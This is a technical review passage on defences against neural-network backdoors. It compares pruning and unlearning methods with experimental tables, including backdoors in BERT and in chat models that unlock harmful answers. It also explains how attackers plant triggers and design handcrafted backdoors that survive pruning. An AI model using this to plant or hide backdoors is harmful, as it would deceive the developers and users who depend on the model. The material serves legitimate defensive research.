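An invented example shows why shared neurons are a problem. Suppose a network tells stop signs from warning signs, which are yellow in the US. It adds up its evidence into one score and outputs "warning" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. One neuron responds to yellow, which helps the network recognize real warning signs, especially faded ones whose shape and symbol are hard to make out. The attacker has also trained this neuron to respond very strongly to a small yellow square, the trigger.

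The score is e + m × h, where e is the evidence from all other neurons, h is the activation of the yellow neuron, and m is a multiplier the defender controls. The neuron is intact at m = 1 and pruned at m = 0.

| Input | e | h | Intact (m = 1) | Weakened (m = 0.55) | Pruned (m = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain stop sign | −3 | 0 | −3, stop | −3, stop | −3, stop |
| Stop sign with trigger | −3 | 5 | +2, warning | −0.25, stop | −3, stop |
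| Clear warning sign | +1 | 2 | +3, warning | +2.1, warning | +1, warning |
| Faded warning sign | −1 | 2 | +1, warning | +0.1, warning | −1, stop |

Pruning the neuron stops the attack but makes the network misclassify every faded warning sign. If half of the test images are warning signs and a fifth of those are faded, clean accuracy falls by 10 points. A defender who accepts a loss of at most 4 points would restore the neuron, which would also restore the backdoor.

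Weakening the neuron can work better than removing it. The network classifies the triggered stop sign correctly when m is below 0.6 and the faded warning sign correctly when m is above 0.5, so any value between 0.5 and 0.6 works for both. An attacker can eliminate this narrow range by making the trigger raise h to 6 instead of 5. Then m has to be below 0.5 for the stop sign and above 0.5 for the warning sign, which is impossible. The defender then has to retrain the network so that other neurons learn to recognise faded signs.

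Recent experiments show similar trade-offs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The attacker leaves all training labels correct, so the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for the normal task. Pruning the least active neurons, without retraining, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points left the ASR unchanged in three of the test settings and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others, with large variation between runs. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), fine-pruning lowered the success of another correct-label backdoor on two image datasets, but clean accuracy also fell substantially.

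A developer who controls the training can try to prevent the sharing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small, simple side branch to the network before training on data that may be poisoned. They found that the backdoor tends to form in this branch, which they discard after training. The developer can therefore cut out a learned backdoor almost like an architectural one, but the method doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

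### Neurons that are easy to disturb

Activity on clean data is a rough guide to which neurons matter. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) test neurons by raising or lowering each one's weights and bias by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. In most of those errors, the network assigned the image to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. A likely reason is that a backdoor neuron has a strong connection to the target class and normally stays near zero, so a modest change is enough to activate it.

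Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide what to remove. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 (pruned) and 1 (kept), and the defender looks for the masks that minimise

α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b).

Here w and b are the weights and biases, L is the average error on clean images, and δ and ξ are the changes to each neuron, which must stay between −ε and ε. The first term is the error of the masked network before any changes. The second is its error after the most damaging changes allowed. The computer alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the masks so that such changes do less harm. Masks on sensitive neurons shrink towards zero, and at the end the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below a cutoff.

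Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4, so a neuron's weights can change by up to 40%. Their cutoff was 0.2, and their α of 0.2 put most of the emphasis on robustness. The method needs little data because it has few numbers to learn. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and gave fine-pruning the same images. The figures below are averages over five runs.

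| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, ANP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 100% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Trigger varies by image, one target | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
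| Trigger varies by image, many targets | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Patch, labels left correct | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Wave pattern, labels left correct | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Average | 97.6% | 21.3% | 1.2% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |

ANP did this by removing about 5% of the neurons (233 for the blended trigger), without retraining. Part of its advantage is that it can prune any layer, whereas fine-pruning removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In a small digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second layer cut the ASR to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left an ASR of 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%.

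Wu and Wang describe ANP as insensitive to its settings. Their results support this over a fairly wide range for the BadNets patch, but less so for the blended trigger. With ε at 0.4, searching for harmful changes in one step left an ASR of 0.5%, but a more thorough ten-step search left 31%, because too many neurons unrelated to the backdoor also began to look sensitive. With ε at 0.1, one step left 65% and ten steps left 0.9%. For a defender without the trigger, Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack and reusing them. This worked in their tests, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor behaves like the known one. Min and colleagues' retuning experiments also showed that a low ASR straight after pruning may not last.

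### What pruning does to a model with no backdoor

Defenders often prune a model on suspicion alone, so it also matters how much accuracy a clean model loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this by running BackdoorBench's defences on "never-poisoned twins", which were trained in the same way as the backdoored models but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. In the BadNets comparison on CIFAR-10, the twins lost 1.05 points of accuracy to fine-pruning and 2.49 to ANP. The backdoored models lost about 6.5 points to ANP, based on the differences that Xu and colleagues report. Wu and Wang had found that ANP lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for the same type of attack, in a slightly different network.

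Even the 2.49 figure is too low for a defender in practice, because BackdoorBench chooses ANP's cutoff by checking the ASR on the test set, which can't be done without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues switched to a rule that doesn't use the ASR, the twins lost 6.44 points instead of 2.49. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the loss rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points.

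The accuracy lost also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a never-poisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Papers that report the accuracy lost to a defence without the size of the clean dataset are therefore hard to compare.

In some published results, fine-pruning seems to improve the model. Xu and colleagues traced this to BackdoorBench's training settings for three attacks, including WaNet. Those settings never reduce the size of the training steps, as a normal schedule would, so the resulting models are under-trained and almost any further training helps them. WaNet's twins gained 1.68 points from fine-pruning under the original settings, but lost 0.86 after Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule.

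Their results on removal are more worrying. Fine-pruning brought the ASR to 5% or lower in all 11 of the BadNets runs. On four other attacks, one of them the blended trigger, fine-pruning and two retraining methods together managed this in 1 of 69 runs. Each method had 23 of those runs, so fine-pruning succeeded at most once in 23 attempts. BadNets, the attack that researchers most often use as a first test, is also one of the easiest to prune away.

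### Cutting connections instead of neurons

If a neuron serves both the task and the backdoor, a defender might keep the neuron and cut only its harmful connection. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) introduced a way to find harmful connections, but applied it to other unwanted behaviour, not to backdoors.

They first write the model as a computation graph and give every edge (a connection between two components) a number w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the receiving component gets the normal signal. At w = 0 it gets a fixed substitute, either zero or the signal's average over the training data. They then train only these numbers, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise

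(error on ordinary data) − α × (error on examples of the bad behaviour) + λ × (a penalty for each cut).

The minus sign steers the search toward cuts that make the model worse at the bad behaviour, and the penalty keeps the number of cuts small. When the search ends, the method cuts only the edges whose numbers are below a threshold.

The main test used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, represented as 158 components joined by 11,611 edges. The behaviour to be removed was toxic text, with examples from an internet forum, and the ordinary data was 10,000 samples of web text. Cutting 12 edges lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had produced the worst output, it fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The model's error on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. Cutting 84 edges lowered the two toxicity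 scores to 0.28 and 0.44.

Fine-tuning the whole model on a similar objective almost eliminated the toxicity, with a score of 0.01, but raised the model's error on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage from 4.6 to 7.4. Cutting 12 edges kept that error at 4.6 but left much of the toxic behaviour in place.

Li, Davies and Nadeau ran a smaller test that is closer to backdoor removal. They trained a digit classifier, then tried to make it forget one digit, such as 3, using 30 examples. They had merged the ten digits into five pairs, so that the search for edges to cut could not disconnect the output for 3 without also losing the other digit in its pair. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on unseen 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, about chance, and accuracy on the other digits from 99% to 97%.

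They name backdoor removal as a promising application. A defender would replace the toxic text with triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen answers, which requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger. No attack success rates exist for this method, and the toxicity results suggest caution, since a backdoor that still works a third of the time remains useful to an attacker.

### Following the active paths of a trigger

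Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, tested whether removing connections eliminates a backdoor. They used a small network that classifies records of internet traffic as benign or malicious, with 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The data comes from simulated attacks on a small company's network and contains about 1.9 million records, roughly 3% of them malicious.

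The trigger uses a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers the packet may pass through. The highest value in a normal record was between 62 and 64, and the attacker set it to 66. Høyheim and colleagues put this value into 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest time-to-live to 61.

For any single input, many neurons in such a network output zero, and the defender can ignore them. The remaining connections form the active paths from the input features to the answer. Along these paths the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the defender can calculate how much each feature contributed.

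Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for all records that the network had classified as benign and grouped similar records, which produced two groups. In the first experiment, the smaller group contained 3,233 records, all with a time-to-live of 66, and this feature accounted for most of the difference between the groups. An analyst would find that suspicious, because time-to-live is normally a poor indicator of whether traffic is malicious.

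To remove the backdoor, they listed the paths that the suspicious group used more than 50 times. On those paths, they set the weights between the time-to-live features and the first hidden layer to zero. The network needed no retraining.

| | One-feature trigger, before | After | Two-feature trigger, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious traffic caught, no trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
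| Malicious traffic caught, with trigger | 5.2% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy on all clean traffic | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered malicious records that the network passes as benign, fell from 94.8% to 9.1% in the first experiment and from 100% to 9.5% in the second. The network misses about 9% of malicious records even without a trigger, so almost nothing of the backdoor was left. The test was probably small, since all of the percentages fit a sample of 10,000 records with 231 malicious ones. In that case, the difference between 9.1% and 9.5% is a single record.

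This case favours the method because the trigger sits in one or two named features that the task hardly needs. A defender who had identified those features could do nearly as well by deleting their columns from the input. A patch on a photograph is harder to remove because every pixel also carries ordinary image content. The defender also needs data in which the trigger appears often enough to form a group, though the data need not be certified clean. Someone who has only downloaded a model will not have such data. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk of training, and they have not yet compared it with other defences on the same data.

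### Pruning transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use attention heads to move information between words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways of choosing which heads to remove from BERT, an older language model, used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure in one experiment and a literary style, such as that of the Bible, in the other. The defender had about 60,000 clean sentences and did not know the trigger.

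After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still classified 41.7% of negative reviews with the sentence-structure trigger as positive, and the best pruning method lowered this to 31.7%. For the style trigger, the rate fell from 35.4% to 28.1%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout. But fine-tuning with larger training steps and no pruning lowered the rates to 33.4% and 28.2%, so pruning added very little beyond this simple change in training settings. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Removing the attention heads that behaved abnormally in backdoored review classifiers improved accuracy on triggered reviews by 22% at best, though the experiment was meant to explain the backdoor, not to remove it.

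The best recent result for pruning comes from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DeCNIP, works on neurons in chat models. In the paper's tests, the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The defender first searches for text strings that have the same effect. These are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the attacker's trigger, but they work almost as well. The defender then finds neurons whose activation changes sharply when such a string is present and multiplies their weights by a small factor.

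The method affected about 0.1% of neurons and needed 50 harmful and 100 ordinary questions. Averaged over five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of attack, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65.2% to 2.9%. With the attacker's original trigger, which the defender had never seen, it was 2.5%. Three other pruning methods left the ASR at about 30%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and general instructions. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

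DeCNIP weakens neurons instead of deleting them for the same reason as in the traffic sign example. When Li, Han and colleagues made the scaling factor very small, the models lost much of their general ability, and when they raised it above 0.1, the backdoor began to return. The paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its list of settings and as 0.1 in its discussion, so anyone repeating the work will have to find the right value again. DeCNIP's search targets only backdoors that unlock harmful answers. It would probably miss a trigger that makes a model write subtly faulty code, because the code would not register as harmful.

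Older methods can require a lot of computation at this scale. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) ran ANP on models that handle both images and text, normally with 500 clean samples, but had to cut this to 128 for a model with 8 billion parameters because 500 required too much computation.

### Backdoors written by hand to survive pruning

All of these methods rely on traits that backdoors acquire in training, such as being concentrated in neurons with low activity. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed that an attacker can avoid those traits by editing the weights directly. The attacker strengthens a trained network's existing weak response to the trigger and connects it to the chosen output. The edits avoid the neurons that a pruning defence would remove first, and the attacker tests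 the backdoor against pruning before releasing the model. The backdoors had success rates of at least 96% and reduced clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points or less.

Hong and colleagues then applied fine-pruning to six of these networks, allowing a 5-point drop in clean accuracy. The handcrafted backdoors still worked on 81% to 96% of triggered images. For comparison, they also tested backdoors from poisoned data, which had success rates of 69% to 98% after fine-pruning and survived better than the handcrafted ones on CIFAR-10. The results are therefore at least as much evidence that fine-pruning works poorly as that handcrafted backdoors are unusually hard to remove. The comparison did not include ANP.

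The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Hong and colleagues' backdoors kept success rates of at least 88% after five passes over clean data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass, but they were retraining the network on a new set of traffic signs, which changes the weights more than further training on familiar images.

Hong and colleagues expect no pruning or retraining method to stop every handcrafted backdoor, for the same reason that no program can find and remove every malicious function in other software. An attacker who knows the defence can keep adjusting the weights until the backdoor survives. This does not rule out methods that catch most backdoors in practice, especially if the attacker does not know which one the defender will use.

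## Unlearning a trigger by retraining against it

In unlearning, the defender retrains the network on triggered images with correct labels, which changes whichever weights link the trigger to the attacker's class. Unlike pruning, this doesn't require the defender to work out which parts of the network carry the backdoor. But defenders rarely know the trigger, so many methods begin by searching for a substitute.

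### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. An attacker would have to change much of each image to make a clean network read every traffic sign as a speed limit sign, but a small sticker is enough in a backdoored network. For each class, the defender can therefore search for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class, and then compare the sizes of these changes.

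The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The stamped image is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For a suspected target class y, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ measures how far its answer is from y, so the first term falls as more images go to the suspected class. The second term adds up the mask values and penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the images.

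The defender then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Wang and colleagues scored each class by how far its trigger size lay from the median, relative to the typical spread, and flagged classes with small triggers and a score above 2. The highest score was above 3 in all six of their backdoored models and below 2 in the six clean counterparts. The search also flagged 23 uninfected classes in one face recogniser, but unlearning their triggers as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

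To remove the backdoor, they took 10% of the training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set. They then measured the attack success rate with the attacker's original trigger.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after | ASR after training on clean images only |
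| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 70.8% | 99.9% | 79.2% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 71.4% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

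In the first four rows, which use Gu and colleagues' poisoned-data attack, retraining was effective only when the images included the trigger. Training on clean images alone barely weakened these backdoors, because they give little training signal while inactive. The architectural backdoor of Langford and colleagues is even harder to unlearn, because even triggered images produce no signal. A search for its trigger would probably fail too, since the search follows small improvements and a logic circuit produces none until the pattern is nearly complete.

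The last two rows are weaker evidence for the method. In these models, the attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and ordinary training on clean images removed most or all of the backdoor without a reconstructed trigger.

### Wrong triggers and multiple triggers

The reconstructions for the two Trojan models were also poor. They appeared in a different part of the image from the real triggers and were less than a fifth of the size. Wang and colleagues used one of them to choose neurons to prune in Trojan Square. After they pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger, which is the only one a defender would have to test with, worked on 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%.

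An attacker can also plant several triggers. Wang and colleagues put nine white squares in different positions on traffic signs, all leading to the same class. One round of search and unlearning removed only one trigger, but three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. When the triggers lead to different classes, small triggers are no longer unusual, so the outlier test became unreliable in the traffic sign model once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The search still found the triggers, and unlearning a reconstructed trigger for every class cut the average ASR to 2.8%, even with all 43 classes backdoored.

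Large triggers cause a similar problem. On 32×32-pixel images of signs, a white square bigger than about 14×14 could no longer be distinguished from the changes needed to reach a class with no backdoor. A backdoor that works only on one class, such as stop signs, is harder to find because the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Even the basic search took 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 people, though dropping unpromising classes early reduced that to 1.3 hours.

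BTI-DBF, a later method, tries to reconstruct a wider range of triggers. It first identifies the internal features that the network needs to classify clean images. It then trains a second network to alter images so that those features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. The defender treats these alterations as the reconstructed trigger and retrains the original network against them. Unlike a single mask and pattern, the alterations can differ from image to image, and the defender does not have to search class by class.

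### Training against the worst perturbation

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, avoid the search for a target class altogether. Their method, I-BAU, looks for one small change that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, trains the network to resist it, and repeats. It aims to solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

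where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change, C for the limit on its size, and L for the error on each of the n clean images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The inner maximum plays the attacker and the outer minimum the defender. A single δ has to work on all n images, as a trigger does. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, finds a separate change for each image.

The obvious approach is to alternate, finding the worst δ and then adjusting θ as though δ were fixed. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and got erratic results. One reason is that adjusting the weights also changes which δ is worst. If H is the average error, its full rate of change with the weights is

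∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

Simple alternation keeps only the first term. The second term would be zero if δ were the exact worst case inside the limit, because a small change in δ would then make no difference to the error. In practice δ is only approximate, so I-BAU estimates the second term and includes it.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small image classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned, giving the defender 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They consider an attack success rate (ASR) near 10% a successful defense on this dataset because random guessing would pick the target class that often.

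| Backdoor | ASR, no defence | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, I-BAU | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, I-BAU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (white square) | 98.3% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 99.8% | 34.0% | 13.0% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Smooth (faint, no sharp edges) | 99.2% | 46.9% | 18.3% | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| Each class sent to the next | 85.0% | 82.9% | 10.5% | 86.4% | 80.3% |
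| Seven triggers, seven targets | 98.4% | No trigger found | 13.0% | 86.0% | 77.4% |

I-BAU's advantage was clearest when several classes were targets, a case where Neural Cleanse's assumptions don't hold. I-BAU took about 7 seconds to bring the attack success rate (ASR) of a typical single-target backdoor below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On German traffic signs, it reduced the ASR to about 5% or less for all eight single-trigger attacks, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

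The CIFAR-10 figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Training against δ gradually lowers both the ASR and clean accuracy, so the result depends on when the defender stops. Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen about as far as that of the most effective competing defence. A defender who cannot measure the ASR cannot choose the stopping point this way, because they do not know which competing defence is most effective.

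Later tests were much less favourable. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) ran BackdoorBench's version of I-BAU on PreAct-ResNet18, a larger network, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Across 12 attacks, it left an average ASR of 50% and reduced clean accuracy by 10 points. The smaller clean dataset is unlikely to fully explain these results. Zeng and colleagues also used 500 images against a Trojan watermark and reduced the ASR to 5.2%, while Min, Pham and Sun measured 98.2% for a closely related Trojan attack. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but a gap this large suggests that I-BAU needs careful tuning for each network.

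### Fine-tuning on clean data without a trigger

Other methods never search for a trigger. They fine-tune on clean images and add something that disturbs the backdoor.

FT-SAM trains the model with sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each step, it shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the error most, then calculates the weight update from that point. Neurons involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights, and this procedure tends to shrink those weights.

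Feature Shift Tuning resets the network's final layer, which turns features into class scores, and retrains the whole network. A penalty keeps the new final layer from becoming similar to the old one, so the network has to learn a different mapping from features to classes.

In Neural Attention Distillation, the defender fine-tunes one copy of the network on clean images to serve as a teacher, then trains another copy to give the right answers while matching the teacher's internal responses. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR to about 13% or less for seven of eight single-trigger attacks, but clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 43% and 79%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. Zeng and colleagues blame this on a routine step that randomly mirrors the training images, which can turn a "keep left" sign into "keep right".

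The method also needs a fair amount of clean data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 70.5%. With 5,000 clean images, the attack success rate fell to 4.5% and clean accuracy fell to 53%. With 500 images, clean accuracy fell to 32%.

### Unlearning, then relearning

Min, Pham and Sun designed ULRL for defenders with few clean images. Like Feature Shift Tuning, it changes the final layer, but it resets only the parts that look suspicious. The "unlearning" in its name means making the network unlearn its normal task, which the defender does only as a diagnostic test.

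In the first phase, the defender trains the network to raise its error on the clean images until it gets fewer than 20% of them right. The final layer has one output neuron per class, and Min, Pham and Sun expected the neurons tied to the backdoor to change most. The defender flags any neuron whose weights have changed by an unusually large amount, then restores all the original weights.

In the second phase, the defender gives the flagged neurons new random weights and trains the whole network to minimise

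(error on clean images) + α × Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ_old),

where the sum covers the flagged neurons, wᵢ is a neuron's new set of weights and wᵢ_old its original set. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the second term pushes each flagged neuron away from its old role.

In a worked example, a CIFAR-10 model had a blended backdoor that made it classify images with the trigger as class 0. The first phase flagged two of the ten output neurons, whose scores exceeded the threshold of 3.5. The neuron for class 0 scored 23.2 and the other scored 12.4. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 28.1% after three passes of relearning, and to 0.5% after eight.

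Min, Pham and Sun tested the method on four datasets, giving each defence 1% of the clean training data. The figures below are averages over 8 to 12 attacks on PreAct-ResNet18. The last three columns show the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR, ANP | ASR, Feature Shift Tuning | ASR, ULRL | Accuracy, ANP | Accuracy, Feature Shift Tuning | Accuracy, ULRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
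| CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 1.2% | −4.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| German traffic signs | 94.9% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 2.5% | −2.2 | −4.4 | +5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 31.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −1.6 | −18.7 | +2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.2% | 42.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −2.6 | −26.5 | +4.6 |

Feature Shift Tuning lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two datasets with the most classes. In both, 1% of the data is only about five images per class, which is probably too few to relearn a whole final layer. ULRL relearns only a few of that layer's neurons.

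ULRL's gains in accuracy come almost entirely from one attack, Blind, which had damaged the models before any defence was applied. The Tiny ImageNet model with this backdoor had a clean accuracy of 2%. ULRL raised that by 54.5 points, but almost any retraining would have helped. Without the Blind models, ULRL lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.9 to 1.7 points on the other datasets, which is still a small loss for such a low ASR.

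The results depend on the network. On VGG19-BN, an older design, ULRL left an average ASR of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on traffic signs. ANP did better, leaving 11.4% and 5.5%. For an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, ULRL left 36.9% and 40.2%. Min, Pham and Sun report that larger training steps remove several of the remaining backdoors, but a defender who cannot measure the ASR would not know to use them. Min, Pham and Sun had also already chosen different step sizes and values of α for different datasets and networks.

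ULRL worked best with 500 to 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With only 50 or 100, it often failed to find the right neurons for the subtler triggers, and its results became less consistent with 2,500 or more.

### Editing weights without training

Hsieh and colleagues' model editing needs even less data and no training. The defender passes a few images through the network, records the average activations in the later half of its layers, and uses them to rescale the weights there. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an activation exceeds the layer's average, the method multiplies the corresponding weights by

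1 − 0.5·z.

An average activation leaves the weights unchanged. An activation two standard deviations above average sets them to zero, and one two below doubles them. If the defender knows the trigger, they use images that contain it, so the method weakens what the trigger activates most. If they don't know the trigger, they use clean images and rely on the disruption also affecting the backdoor.

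With 50 images, editing took about a thousandth of the time needed to retrain the model, and as few as four images could be enough. The ASR usually fell close to zero, but Hsieh and colleagues found that this was often because the edited models had forgotten the entire target class. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the target was "bird", and most edited models no longer recognised any birds.

They therefore added a repair step, a short round of fine-tuning on the same small dataset. The table shows its effect with 512 images.

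| Model | Trigger known? | ASR before | ASR, edited | ASR, repaired | Bird accuracy, edited | Bird accuracy, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 94.5% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| ResNet18 | No | 94.5% | 0.3% | 23.1% | 0.1% | 55.0% |
| VGG16 | No | 96.3% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% | 57.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | No | 95.7% | 6.1% | 84.7% | 4.2% | 46.5% |

When the defender did not know the trigger, repairing VGG16 and MobileNetV3 restored both their ability to recognize birds and most of the backdoor. In those two networks, editing had mostly suppressed the target class and left the link from the trigger to that class intact. The repair used only clean images, so the backdoor returned without any action by an attacker.

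Hsieh and colleagues' headline score hides this problem. The score is the proportional drop in ASR multiplied by the model's clean accuracy relative to that of a model retrained on clean data. The edited ResNet18 in the first row scores 93 out of 100 although it cannot recognise birds, because losing one class in ten lowers overall accuracy only slightly. Anyone comparing unlearning methods should therefore also check accuracy on the target class.

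### Resetting features while the model runs

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) does report target-class accuracy. Unusually, the defender leaves all the weights unchanged and adds a check just before the final layer, where the network has reduced each image to a list of numbers called its feature vector (512 numbers in ResNet-18).

Yu first tested a more obvious repair, which finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the feature vectors and removes their component in that direction. Even with 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered images to find the direction, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 68% for WaNet's warping trigger, 89% for a blended trigger and 94% for SIG, a wave pattern. The repair worked well only on the BadNets patch, where the ASR fell to 14%.

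This happens because the trigger shifts features in nearly the same direction that the network uses to recognise the target class. Suppose the target class leads the runner-up by 10 points on a triggered image. If removing the component lowers the target's score by 6 and raises the best other score by 2, the target still leads by 2, so the network still predicts it. Removal works only when the combined change exceeds the original lead, and the change was usually too small for the three harder triggers.

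InstantForget instead separates detection from correction. From 2,000 clean images, the defender calculates the average feature vector μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary together. Each new image with feature vector h gets the score

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is large when the features form an unusual combination. The defender sets a threshold that about 10% of clean images exceed. If an image scores above it, the method replaces h with

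(1 − β)·h + β·M,

where M is the average feature vector of clean images outside the target class. Images below the threshold pass through unchanged.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, InstantForget cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks from 99.5% to 7.1%. ASR remained highest for WaNet, at 27.7%, and fell below 1% for the other three. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class from 96.9% to 84.7%. Yu compared InstantForget with four defences from BackdoorBench, including I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation, and it had the lowest ASR on every attack. The comparison leaves out ANP, FT-SAM and Neural Cleanse, which Yu could not get working in the test setup.

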